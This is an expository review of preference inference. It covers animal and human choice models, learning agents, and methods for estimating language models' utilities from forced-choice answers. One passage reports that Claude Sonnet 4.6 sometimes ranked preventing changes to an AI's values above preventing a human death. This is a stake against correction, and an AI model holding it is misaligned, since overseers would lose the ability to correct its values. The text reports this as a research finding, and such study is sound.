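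Smooth mixtures and hidden goals predict different choices when one option is a compromise between goals. Suppose an animal chooses once among three options, with rewards of 3, 0 and 2 under one goal and 0, 3 and 2 under the other. If the animal weighs both goals equally at the same time, the rewards are 1.5, 1.5 and 2, and it chooses the third option 45% of the time. If it pursues one goal at a time, each half the time, it chooses the third option only 26% of the time. An experiment with such options could distinguish the two models even if nobody knew when the animal switched goals.

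For now, the evidence favours separate goals with timing that varies from trip to trip. The evidence on whether the needs behind those goals change abruptly is weaker.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong rewards

A model can predict behaviour well and still have the wrong rewards, because many rewards lead to the same policy. Even for a single goal, HIQL's equations determine the rewards of the actions in a state only up to an added constant. The observer can choose a different constant for each state and, by adjusting the rewards of actions that lead to that state, still predict exactly the same behaviour. A map of estimated rewards therefore partly reflects the method's convention for choosing these constants.

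The simulations with known rewards confirm that a model can predict actions better than another but recover the rewards less accurately. Zhu and colleagues measured error by using the true rewards to compare the results of the agent's own policy with those of the policy implied by each estimated reward function. For the goal of reaching the destination, HIQL had an error of 5.58 and dynamic IRL, with its best setting, had an error of 2.97, although HIQL predicted the agent's actions better. In Sheng and colleagues' simulation, PRISM made the best predictions. They write that it also had the lowest error for both goals, but in their own results for reaching the destination, its error was 2.40, compared with 2.06 for a model with one fixed reward. In Ke and colleagues' simulation, all four versions of SWIRL predicted better than a model with a single fixed reward, but three of them got the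 rewards wrong.

Another of Ke and colleagues' experiments shows that a model can predict behaviour well without a reward. They studied mice wandering in an empty arena and described their behaviour as a series of actions such as grooming and sniffing. They compared SWIRL with a model that has hidden modes but no rewards and learns which action tends to follow which. As they point out, the basic version of SWIRL reduces to the model without rewards in this setting. The two models can describe exactly the same behaviour, because every policy without zero probabilities is optimal for some reward. SWIRL predicted better, but this must be due to how the researchers fitted the models.

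A recovered change in reward may also reflect something other than a change in preferences. Sheng and colleagues applied PRISM to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control, and it divided the recordings into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. A person who moves a cup across a table goes through all these phases while wanting the same thing. Zhu and colleagues studied nine mice that chose between two water spouts, only one of which worked at any time. HIQL found three modes, in which the mice chose correctly 86%, 64% and 56% of the time. The working spout changed whenever a mouse had mastered it, so some switches between modes may reflect what the mice had learned about the spouts rather than what they wanted.

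Researchers can check a recovered reward against a measurement that the method didn't use. The recordings from the empty arena include levels of dopamine, a chemical that carries reward-related signals in the brain. SWIRL's reward maps had correlations of 0.40 and 0.48 with dopamine in two of its five modes. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which analyzed the same experiment, reports a correlation of around 0.3 for average rewards. These correlations suggest that the estimates capture something real, but even the highest explains less than a quarter of the variation in dopamine.

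Changing the environment is a more direct test. If the mouse in the earlier example starts at home and an attempt to reach the port now fails half the time, the expected later reward from heading there is halved, but the reward for the trip itself stays the same. The three reward histories in the table all predicted that the mouse would choose the port 73% of the time before this change, and they now predict 73%, 62% and 38%.

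Shehab and colleagues ran a simulated version of this test with a second method. Like dynamic IRL, it assumes that a few maps generate the rewards at every step, but it lets the weights change in any way. It looks for the reward history that needs the fewest maps, using a standard approximation to make the search practical. The team estimated rewards in an open grid, then used them to predict an agent's behaviour in a grid with added walls and in one with "sticky" cells that are hard to leave. Scores closer to zero are better.

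| Basis for the prediction | Walls | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Fewest maps | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Dynamic IRL | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| One fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Old policy, repeated unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The rewards from the fewest-maps method worked almost as well as the true ones. With added walls, the rewards from dynamic IRL gave worse predictions than assuming the agent would keep behaving as it had in the open grid. The true rewards in this test were mixtures of two maps, which suits the fewest-maps method. But dynamic IRL makes the same assumption, and it had the further advantage that the weights followed a random walk, as it assumes.

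The labyrinth studies tested their predictions only in the maze the training data came from. Closing a corridor would show which estimated rewards still predict the animals' choices, once the mice had time to discover the new layout.

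## Inferring the preferences of an agent that is still learning them

A mouse in an unfamiliar maze changes its route as it discovers the layout, even if it wants the same things all along. People who start work in a new part of town try several cafés before settling on one. In both cases the utilities are fixed but the choices drift, because the agent is still learning what it likes or how to get it. An observer who assumes that such an agent has nothing left to learn will misread its early choices, and one who fits a model of drifting utilities will mistake the learning for a change in utilities.

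### Ten choices between two cafés

Suppose a newcomer chooses between cafés A and B every day. At first she expects both to have a utility of 0, and she learns a café's true utility after a single visit. She chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, using her current beliefs about the utilities. Over ten days she picks B, B, B, B, A, A, A, B, A, A.

An observer who assumes that she is settled counts five visits to each café and estimates a utility difference of 0. Modelling her learning gives a different answer:

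- The first choice contains no information, because she expected the same from both cafés.
- The next four choices compare B's true utility with the 0 she still expects from A. She picks B three times out of four, so B's estimated utility is log 3 = 1.10.
- The last five choices compare two cafés she knows. She picks A four times out of five, so A is log 4 = 1.39 better than B.

Five choices are too few for an accurate estimate (the standard error of the 1.39 is about 1.1), and the estimate of 0 is also biased. The bias shrinks if she keeps visiting both cafés, because the first few days have little effect on an estimate based on 1,000 days.

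More data would not help if she were a greedy learner, who always picks the café with the higher current estimate. After one pleasant visit to B, she would never try A. An observer who assumed she had finished learning would become increasingly certain that she prefers B, even if A would have suited her better. Modelling her learning can't recover A's utility in this case, but it shows that her choices carry no information about it.

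An early choice may not even reflect the agent's current best guess about what it prefers. Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013) explain in *Learning Models* that consumers who plan ahead may try a brand they expect to like less, because the information is useful for later purchases. If they dislike risk, they may instead stay with a familiar brand they expect to be slightly worse.

In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) simulated one with four options, each of which paid 1 or 0 with an unknown probability. Observers saw five of the agent's choices but no payoffs, and were scored on how much probability density they then assigned to the true payoff probabilities. The scale was logarithmic, and an observer who had seen nothing would score 0. Observers who knew the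 agent's learning strategy scored between 0.02 and 0.95 across five strategies. Those who assumed the agent's preferences were already settled scored between −0.30 and 0.20, and for three of the strategies they did worse than if they had seen nothing.

### Why a learner can reveal more than a settled agent

Settled choices reveal only the differences between utilities, but the learner's choices in the café example also revealed their absolute level. Suppose the true utilities of A and B are either 2 and 1 or −1 and −2. A settled customer picks A 73% of the time in both cases. A learner who starts at B returns there the next day 73% of the time in the first case but only 12% of the time in the second, because B turned out worse than she expects A to be. Her initial expectation works like a third option of known utility. An observer who doesn't know what she expected can't infer the level from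 her choices.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, studied such learners in sequential tasks. Their settled agent knows the long-run value of every action in every state and picks actions with probabilities proportional to e^(β × value), so a higher β means less noise. Their learners choose by the same rule but start with an estimate of 0 for every action. After each trajectory, they update the estimate for each action they took in each state:

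new estimate = (N × old estimate + target) / (N + 1)

N counts how often the learner has taken that action in that state. Three kinds of learner use different targets:

- **Q-learning** uses the reward just received plus the discounted estimated value of the next state.
- **Direct evaluation** uses the total discounted reward that the learner went on to collect in that trajectory.
- **TD(λ)** blends the two. It is the same as Q-learning at λ = 0 and direct evaluation at λ = 1.

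The observer starts with a list of candidate reward functions. For each candidate, the observer works out what rewards the learner would have received so far, what it would have learned from them, and how probable its next trajectory would then be. The observer then assigns more probability to the candidates that predict the trajectories well.

In the simplest example, one action usually produces an apple and the other a banana, but with probability ε the results are swapped. At ε = 0.5 the choice makes no difference, so a settled agent picks at random and reveals nothing about its taste. A learner that gets an apple becomes more likely to repeat its action if it prefers apples, and less likely if it prefers bananas. This reveals which fruit it prefers, even though its action didn't affect which one it got. When ε is small, the settled agent's choices reveal more than the learner's.

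Giles and Chan then built a task with four candidate reward functions that all lead to the same settled behaviour. The candidates differ by the kind of shift in state values that made the mouse's reward histories indistinguishable. Such a shift adds the same amount to the value of every action in a state, so it doesn't affect the choices of an agent that knows all the values. It does affect a learner's choices while some actions are untried, because the learner's estimates for those are still 0. After 500 trajectories from a direct-evaluation learner with β = 5, the observer was practically certain of the right reward function, while 500 trajectories from a settled agent gave no information about which was right.

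Learners were only sometimes more informative than settled agents. In a grid of 25 cells, a Q-learner could reveal more than a settled agent when choices were noisy (β = 2), but revealed less when they were precise (β = 10). In small random environments, each of the learner's trajectories revealed less, but 200 of them together revealed more. Giles and Chan explain that a settled agent keeps answering the same informative question, while a learner answers many different questions that are each less informative. In the four-option bandit from Chan and colleagues, a settled agent scored 1.55, and its preferences were easier to infer than those of any of the five learners.

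### Getting the learning model wrong

The advantage of observing a learner disappears if the observer mistakes it for a settled agent. In the grid, two cells could each have one of five rewards, so there were 25 possible combinations, each with a prior probability of 4%. After seeing 181 trajectories from a Q-learner, an observer who assumed a settled agent gave the true combination a probability barely above 4%. Mistaking a settled agent for a learner was about as harmful.

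The earliest trajectories misled the observer most, and the problem eased as the learner converged. Giles and Chan think this justifies letting people practise before researchers record their behaviour. That is safe, but it discards informative data. With direct-evaluation learners, trajectories were most informative near the start, when few past experiences could explain a change in behaviour.

Smaller mistakes about the learning rule did less damage. When the agent's λ was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value between 0 and 0.8 still gave the true rewards a probability of at least 20%. Only the most extreme mismatches were as bad as ignoring learning altogether. The test was fairly easy, because the observer always knew the agent's starting estimates, step sizes and β.

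### Guarantees without a known learning rule

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer without knowing how the agent learns, under two assumptions about the agent. A no-regret learner's average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best action, approaches zero. A Boltzmann learner chooses with a constant level of noise, and its reward estimates approach the truth in the sense that its largest error at each choice, summed over T choices, is at most f(T), which grows more slowly than T.

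| What the observer wants to recover | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| The choice probabilities that the true rewards imply | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The size of every reward | Impossible | Guaranteed |

For a no-regret learner, the observer can predict that the latest action is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, someone who acts on these predictions loses at most 1 more in total than the learner does. The observer cannot infer the sizes of the rewards, because an agent that always picks A has no regret whether A is the only rewarding action or all actions are equally good. Whatever the observer predicts, the total error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, in at least one of these cases.

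For a Boltzmann learner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an averaging strategy. The estimated reward of an action is

(1/β) × (log of its share of choices − average log share across all actions),

plus a constant that fixes the zero point. With two actions, the estimated difference is (1/β) × log(choices of A / choices of B). At β = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry estimate from all the choices pooled together. The algorithm therefore doesn't model learning at all. It works because the agent's early mistakes make up an ever smaller share of the record.

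Once the agent has tried all K actions, the largest error after t of T choices is, with probability 1 − δ, at most about

(2 / βκ) × √(2 log(2KT/δ) / t) + f(t) / (κt),

where κ is the smallest probability of any action, either in the record so far or under the true rewards. The first term comes from the randomness of choices and the second from the agent's own mistakes. If f(t) = √t, both terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√t, so halving the error takes about four times as many choices. If the agent learns so slowly that f(t) = t^0.9, halving the second term takes about 1,000 times as many.

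The bound is very loose. For two actions whose rewards differ by 1, with β = 1 and f(t) = √t, the bound at 95% confidence allows each reward to be off by 0.42 after 10,000 choices. Sampling noise alone would typically produce an error of about 0.01.

The guarantee extends to tasks with many states, where the observer applies the same formula in each state and recovers long-run action values instead of immediate rewards. Errors in rarely visited states count for less. With a single state, the two conjectures are partly settled, because nearly correct rewards imply nearly correct choice probabilities and a nearly optimal action. The conjectured bound would improve on this by not depending on κ, so it would remain useful when the agent rarely takes some actions.

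### What the moment of giving up reveals

An observer who knows the learning rule can do better than the impossibility results suggest. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, study an agent that tries all the options in turn and drops one as soon as its average reward is clearly too low. An option that is much worse than the best gets dropped early. If the agent plans T choices in total and drops an option after trying it n times, the estimated gap to the best option is

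2 × √(2 log T / n).

With T = 10,000, an option that the agent drops after 295 tries is worse by about 0.5, and one it drops after about 1,840 tries is worse by 0.2. An observer who never sees a reward can therefore infer the size of the difference from the agent's choices.

This fails for an agent that explores at random for a fixed period and then commits to the option with the best average. An observer can tell from its choices which option that is, but not how much worse the others are.

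Guo and colleagues also prove that no method can have an error below about 1/(16√n) in general, where n is the expected number of times the agent tries the option. Efficient learners are therefore hard to learn from, because they try inferior options only on the order of log T times in T rounds. If T is 10,000, halving this lower bound requires increasing T to 10^16.

Other methods also rely on detailed knowledge of the learner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) infers rewards from the changes between successive policies, which the observer must see. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only states and actions but assumes the observer knows the agent's learning rate.

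In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) instead estimate how much better the agent currently believes one option is than another. That is the right quantity for predicting the agent's next choice, but someone who wants to help the agent needs the true rewards. The method infers these beliefs from the agent's choice probabilities, so it fails once the agent picks one option almost every time. In one simulation, the observer estimated those probabilities from batches of 500 to 2,000 choices during which the agent learned nothing, which would be hard to arrange with people.

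### When the observer can also act

An observer who can intervene can get a greedy learner to try the other café instead of waiting for the learner to choose it. In the assistive bandit from Chan and colleagues, a person proposes an option in each round, a robot decides which option to take, and only the person sees the reward. The robot can therefore choose an option the person hasn't tried and watch what they propose next.

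A robot that always takes the person's most frequent choice works well if the person's preferences are settled, but with a greedy learner it can leave both of them stuck with an inferior option. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this if it keeps trying every option, though less and less often, as long as the person proposes the option with the best average so far more often than any other.

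They then trained robots for 50-round games with four options. The table shows how much total reward a robot added compared with the person playing alone.

| Person's strategy | Robot has the correct model | Robot assumes "best so far" | Robot assumes a settled person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best so far, with 10% random choices | 2.13 | 2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeat after a reward, otherwise switch | 3.75 | 0.94 | −1.97 |
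| Choose each option as often as it seems likely to be best (Thompson sampling) | 0.60 | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Favour uncertain options, with some noise | 2.43 | 1.76 | 1.28 |
| Nearly optimal exploration | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

When the robot assumed that the person's preferences were already settled, it usually left them worse off than if they had no help. Some wrong models of how the person learns also did harm. For example, a robot trained for Thompson sampling left a "best so far" learner worse off by 2.18. The tolerance for wrong values of λ in the grid therefore doesn't extend to entirely different ways of learning.

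A person who repeats a choice after a reward and otherwise switches learns poorly alone but makes an excellent partner for an assistant, because each proposal shows whether the last option gave a reward. With help, this person earned 3.5 less total reward than always taking the best option would have, close to the 3.2 lost by the best unassisted strategy. Across 12 strategies, those whose first five choices revealed more about the best option tended to lose less reward with help (correlation −0.82).

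All the people in these experiments were simulated. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) adds risk aversion but lets the robot see the rewards, which makes them much easier to infer.

### Learning or a real change in preferences

Choice probabilities alone can't show whether an agent is learning. If the probability of choosing A rises from 50% to 73% over a month, the agent may have discovered that A is better by 1 unit of utility, or may have come to like it more. Lachaab and colleagues, whose model lets preferences change over time, list consumer learning as one possible cause of such changes.

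When a change occurs relative to the agent's experiences is more informative. The newcomer's choices shifted right after her first visit to A, whereas drift need not follow her visits. In the standard model Ching and colleagues describe, a consumer's beliefs depend on how many times they have used a brand and how good it was each time, but not on when they used it. Each new experience also changes beliefs less than the one before. Researchers can therefore estimate utilities from experienced buyers and the learning process from inexperienced ones. This kind of learning is a poor explanation for preferences that keep changing in experienced buyers.

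Habit is harder to rule out because it also depends on past choices. *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia* finds that repeat purchases of margarine and orange juice fit a model in which buying a brand makes people like it more, but not one in which they learn about it. Ching and colleagues, however, report that learning and deliberate trials mattered a good deal for diapers. They also describe a learning model and a model of stocking up at home that fitted essentially the same purchases about equally well.

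Existing differences between people can look like learning too. *Disentangling Preferences and Learning in Brand Choice Models* combined consumers' purchases with a survey of their preferences, and found that a standard model vastly overstated how much they learned when it left out the survey. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) derives tests of whether choices are consistent with learning when people's preferences are unknown, but these tests can't recover what information people received.

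Observers can infer more if they also record outcomes and expectations. Ching and colleagues recommend asking people to rate the options repeatedly as they learn, and cite a study of computer buyers that did so. A large shift in someone's ratings after they read a review suggests that the review taught them something. An experimenter could also give people a free coffee at café A and ask how it was. If they are learning, those who disliked it should go there less often afterwards, whereas habit would make people more likely to return whether or not they liked it.

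## Estimating a language model's utilities from variable answers

An observer can ask an unchanged language model the same question twice, which is impossible with people because they learn, tire and remember their earlier answers. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, normally stay fixed while people use it, and a new conversation contains no trace of earlier ones. If a fixed model answers the same question differently in separate conversations, the variation must be fluctuation or response error rather than drift in its preferences. A later version has different weights, so comparing versions is a separate task.

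The immediate source of the variation is a random draw among the possible answers, using probabilities the model computes. The experimenter can change how random the draw is through a setting called temperature, which divides the log-odds. If the log-odds of "A" over "B" are 1, the model answers "A" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and always at 0. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to answers given at temperature 0.5 therefore produces utility differences twice as large as at temperature 1.

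A model that runs on a company's servers may not behave the same way every time. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 chose the first of two film summaries 11% of the time in one run of a test and 49% of the time in another run of the same test on the same day.

Fresh conversations also have a drawback. Each session contains only one answer, so Birnbaum's comparison of answers within and between sessions isn't possible, and repeating a question yields only a choice probability.

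### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used fresh conversations to estimate utilities for 23 language models. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or an asteroid devastating Earth. Each question presented two outcomes as observations about the state of the world and asked the model which implied state it would prefer, with only "A" or "B" allowed as an answer. They asked each question 20 times, ten times with the options in each order, and used the share of answers favoring each outcome as the probability that the model would choose it.

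There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. The researchers asked about 8,965 of them, which comes to about 179,000 answers per model, and chose the pairs step by step:

1. Compare every outcome with two others picked at random, and fit the utilities.
2. Among the remaining pairs, look for those in the closest 10% by estimated utility and the lowest 20% by number of earlier comparisons.
3. Ask about up to 500 of these pairs, relaxing the limits or adding random pairs if there are too few.
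4. Fit the utilities again and return to step 2.

Choices between options of similar utility are the most informative about utility differences. Mazeika and colleagues found that favoring such pairs gave more accurate estimates than asking about the same number of random pairs.

Their Thurstonian model gives every outcome a normally distributed utility with its own mean μ and variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

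This is the probit model with a different amount of noise for each pair. The researchers tested it on random pairs left out of the fit, counting the pairs in which the language model usually chose the outcome with the higher mean. Accuracy was 92.0% for GPT-4o and 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Across language models, accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

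In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models and four sets of outcomes. Accuracy averaged 94.4% and ranged from 88.9% to 100%.

These figures give little information about how strong the preferences are, because they count only which outcome wins. Many random pairs are also easy to predict, such as the kayak against the asteroid. In three of Zhou and Ackerman's four sets, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved in different groups, so the rule that more lives are better would alone predict many choices. Accuracy was lowest, at 92.1%, for the fourth set, which consisted of policy proposals.

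### What a variance for each outcome means

In the earlier example of fluctuation, a model with equal noise ranked C above B because C's utility fluctuated. Giving each outcome its own variance can correct this. If C has a larger variance, the Thurstonian model can reproduce all three choice probabilities (0.841 for A over B, 0.802 for A over C and 0.556 for B over C) while ranking B above C. The observer needs at least four outcomes to estimate the variances, because with three outcomes the model has four free numbers and only three choice probabilities to fit.

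When an outcome has a large variance, a language model's choices involving it are closer to 50–50 across questions than its mean would suggest. If the means of two outcomes differ by 3, the model picks the one with the higher mean 99.9% of the time when their variances add up to 1, but 93% of the time when they add up to 4. A large variance need not mean that a hidden utility rises and falls between conversations, because the same question with the options in the same order produces the same probabilities every time, apart from small numerical differences. The outcome's description may instead be vague, so that its meaning depends on the other option. A habit of picking the first option, or a poor fit, could have the same effect.

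The variances are probably less accurate than the means, because the procedure favours close pairs, which provide little information about noise. Mazeika and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 between the means estimated at different temperatures. But uniform stretching doesn't affect a correlation, so this result can't show whether temperature changed the size of the differences between means.

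*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses 12,500 comparisons of 500 items and gives every item the same fixed variance. Fixing the variance halves the number of values to estimate, but would misrank C again.

### When the order of the options decides

Asking about each pair of outcomes in both orders keeps a preference for the letter "A" from looking like a preference for an outcome. But a model that always answers "A" will look indifferent between the two outcomes, because if each order is asked ten times, each outcome wins ten times out of 20.

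Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model is indifferent between two options when its choice depends on their order. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. It picked the money in both orders when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over the two orders also improved held-out accuracy across many models. The researchers conclude that models have learned to express indifference by always picking the same letter.

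A constant push towards the first option would produce the same results. It would decide every comparison in which the utility difference is smaller than the push, and averaging over the two orders would improve the fit because the push doesn't depend on the outcomes. Suppose x is better than y by 1 in Bradley–Terry units, and being first adds 3 to an option's log-odds. The model chooses x 98% of the time when x is first and 12% of the time when it is second. The average is 55%, which corresponds to a difference of only 0.2. The money and the car may therefore differ in utility, but by less than the push.

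A separate term for position avoids this shrinkage. In the example, the log-odds of x are 4 in one order and −2 in the other, and their average is the correct 1. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) included such a term in their Bradley–Terry model in *AI Revealed Preferences* and found large position biases in several of the 20 models they tested. But this method needs some variation in the answers. With ten answers per order, the first option would win all 20 times in about 23% of experiments like the one above, and the answers would then show no preference for x.

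The order in which options appear can affect a large share of a model's choices. In one test from *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, order decided 72% of the comparisons Llama 3.1 70B made between product descriptions it had written and others. The model chose its own text in 63% of all comparisons and in 83% of those that order did not decide. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that position matters mainly when two options are close in utility. Adaptive selection targets such pairs.

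### What the question implies

The most widely discussed results from *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates, such as GPT-4o's apparent willingness to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. One objection is that the model is comparing pieces of news. Learning that doctors have cured 1,000 people of a disease also means learning that 1,000 people had it, which is worse news in a country where the disease is rare. A model could therefore prefer to hear of the cures in another country without valuing that country's people more.

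Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Each description is relative to an unstated baseline, so a model that believes cancer has already been cured may place little value on a report of the cure. They say they found little distortion in practice, but they think the effect of baselines is worth studying.

Calculating exchange rates can also magnify small differences. For each group, the researchers fit the utility of saving N lives as a × log N + b. If a is the same for two groups and their values of b differ by d, the exchange rate is e^(d/a). When d is 0.5, the exchange rate is 1.6 if a is 1 but 12 if a is 0.2, so a model that responds weakly to the number of lives will appear to value groups very unequally.

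Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, object to forced choice. When they added an option for indifference, high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* did not replicate. This suggests that the preferences were weak, though not necessarily absent, since a model with a slight preference can still choose the neutral answer. In a separate test on survey questions, reversing the answer scale or asking for a number instead of words often shifted the model's answers by more than human answers typically differ between countries.

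Mazeika and colleagues ran control experiments on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request and changed the labels of the options. The estimated utilities remained highly correlated across these changes. This is good evidence that the answers don't depend on superficial wording, but the researchers kept the forced choice and the unstated baseline in every experiment.

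### Giving the choice a purpose

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested a larger change by asking five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated purpose. The models could reason briefly before answering. One experiment ranked 15 countries on traits such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. The other estimated utilities for 50 outcomes from all 1,225 pairs, with 20 answers per pair in each context.

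| What changed | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased question | Country choices, Llama 3.3 70B | 3 of 30 tests significant (10%) |
| Temperature | Country choices, Llama 3.3 70B | 8 of 150 tests significant (5%) |
| Purpose | Country choices, Llama 3.3 70B | 22 of 60 tests significant (37%) |
| Purpose | Rankings of 50 outcomes, five models | Average correlation 0.96 |
| Purpose | Rank of each outcome, five models | 61% changed significantly between at least two contexts |
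| Purpose | Ratio of two outcomes' utilities, five models | Largest value typically 2.47 times the smallest |

Temperature had no more effect than chance would produce at the 5% level, but purpose clearly mattered. The correlation of 0.96 leaves room for many local changes because the list included both nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and no context is likely to reverse the order of those two. Some of these changes are important. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing changes to an AI's values ranked above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions when the task was a school essay, for two when it was a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

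The figure of 2.47 overstates the effect of context. It compares the highest and lowest of five estimates, which would differ because of sampling error alone. If every estimate had a standard error of 10%, five contexts with identical utilities would typically give a ratio of about 1.4. Ratios also become unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. The average shift between two contexts, a factor of 1.55, is a better guide, though sampling error inflates it too.

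These preferences may also not be the model's own, because a model writing a Reddit post may choose what it expects such a post to argue. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user wants. The distinction hardly matters for predicting the model's choices in that task, but it does matter for learning what the model itself values.

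### Longer conversations

An unrelated conversation seems to affect a model's utilities less than a new purpose does. Mazeika and colleagues inserted records of software repairs before the questions and measured the utilities of seven outcomes at ten points as the record grew. For GPT-4o-mini, the fitted change in utility per step was between −0.06 and 0.07.

Earlier answers could matter more than unrelated text. *AMEL* (2026) studies judgements, not utilities, and places 5 to 50 questions and answers before each test item, with 90% of the answers "yes" in some conditions and 90% "no" in others. The effect on the next judgement did not grow with the length of this history. *Drift No More?* (2025) finds that models' departures from a user's instructions level off during long conversations and shrink after reminders. These results make steady, unlimited drift less likely, though utilities could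 still change within a conversation.

### One ranking or several

A single utility function may fail even when the context stays the same. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks concerned facts (city populations and isotope half-lives), and two concerned jokes and moral dilemmas.

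They tested strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if an agent usually chooses A over B and B over C, it chooses A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Nearly every combination of model and task violated this by more than sampling error could explain, and violations remained when the wording and the order of the options were held constant.

Unequal variances could explain some of the failures that Chawla and colleagues found, because their test assumes the same noise for every item. In the example with A, B and C, the agent has one average ranking but violates the condition, choosing A over B 84% of the time and A over C only 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues' conclusion that no single ranking with random noise can explain the choices is therefore too strong. However, unequal variances could not explain the cycle they found in GPT-OSS 20B's majority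 choices. When the model had to choose whom to sacrifice, it usually picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

A mixture of Bradley–Terry models predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. The effective number of rankings varied by model and task, from 1 to almost 5. Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking for moral dilemmas and about three for jokes.

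These rankings are not necessarily separate sets of values. Fitting DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations took about three rankings. Denver was third in two of them but 41st in the one with the most weight, which looks like confusion about Denver. Chawla and colleagues treat the rankings as a description of behaviour, not of a mechanism, and their mixture model has no term for position bias.

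Other experiments test whether utilities carry over to different kinds of behaviour. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) had eight models trade points against other goals in six scenarios. Choices depended significantly on the intensity of the scenario in 23 of 48 cases, and only 15 of those had a switching point within the tested range. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire.

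A model's ranking of outcomes can predict its choices without predicting its effort. Zhou and Ackerman offered to reward models' good writing with a donation to a cause the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which cause was on offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Work done by models that were simply urged to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons.

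The evidence supports a broad ranking of outcomes that holds across changes of wording and most changes of context, but not a single utility function per model that fixes exchange rates or the order of closely ranked outcomes.

### Comparing versions

Differences between versions can be much larger than differences between contexts. On the moral dilemmas, the rankings of Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B had a correlation of 0.06. The two models differ in size as well as generation, so Chawla and colleagues' comparison can't show which caused the disagreement. Models from different companies can agree far more closely. Wang and colleagues let 20 models choose which questions to answer and then made them answer. The median correlation between two models' rankings of ten question types was 0.79. For work tasks from nine industries, the correlations were around 0.5 to 0.6.

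A changed utility may also reflect changed beliefs, which can alter the ranking of outcomes. If a newer version has learned that a disease is now curable, its utility for news of the cure falls even if its preferences are the same. If the newer version answers more consistently, all its utility differences grow by the same factor, but the ranking stays the same.

Fine-tuning allows a cleaner comparison because researchers know what they changed. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. For ordinary updates, an observer could estimate the old version's utilities twice from separate sets of answers. The new version's utilities have measurably changed only if they differ from the old version's by more than those two estimates differ from each other.
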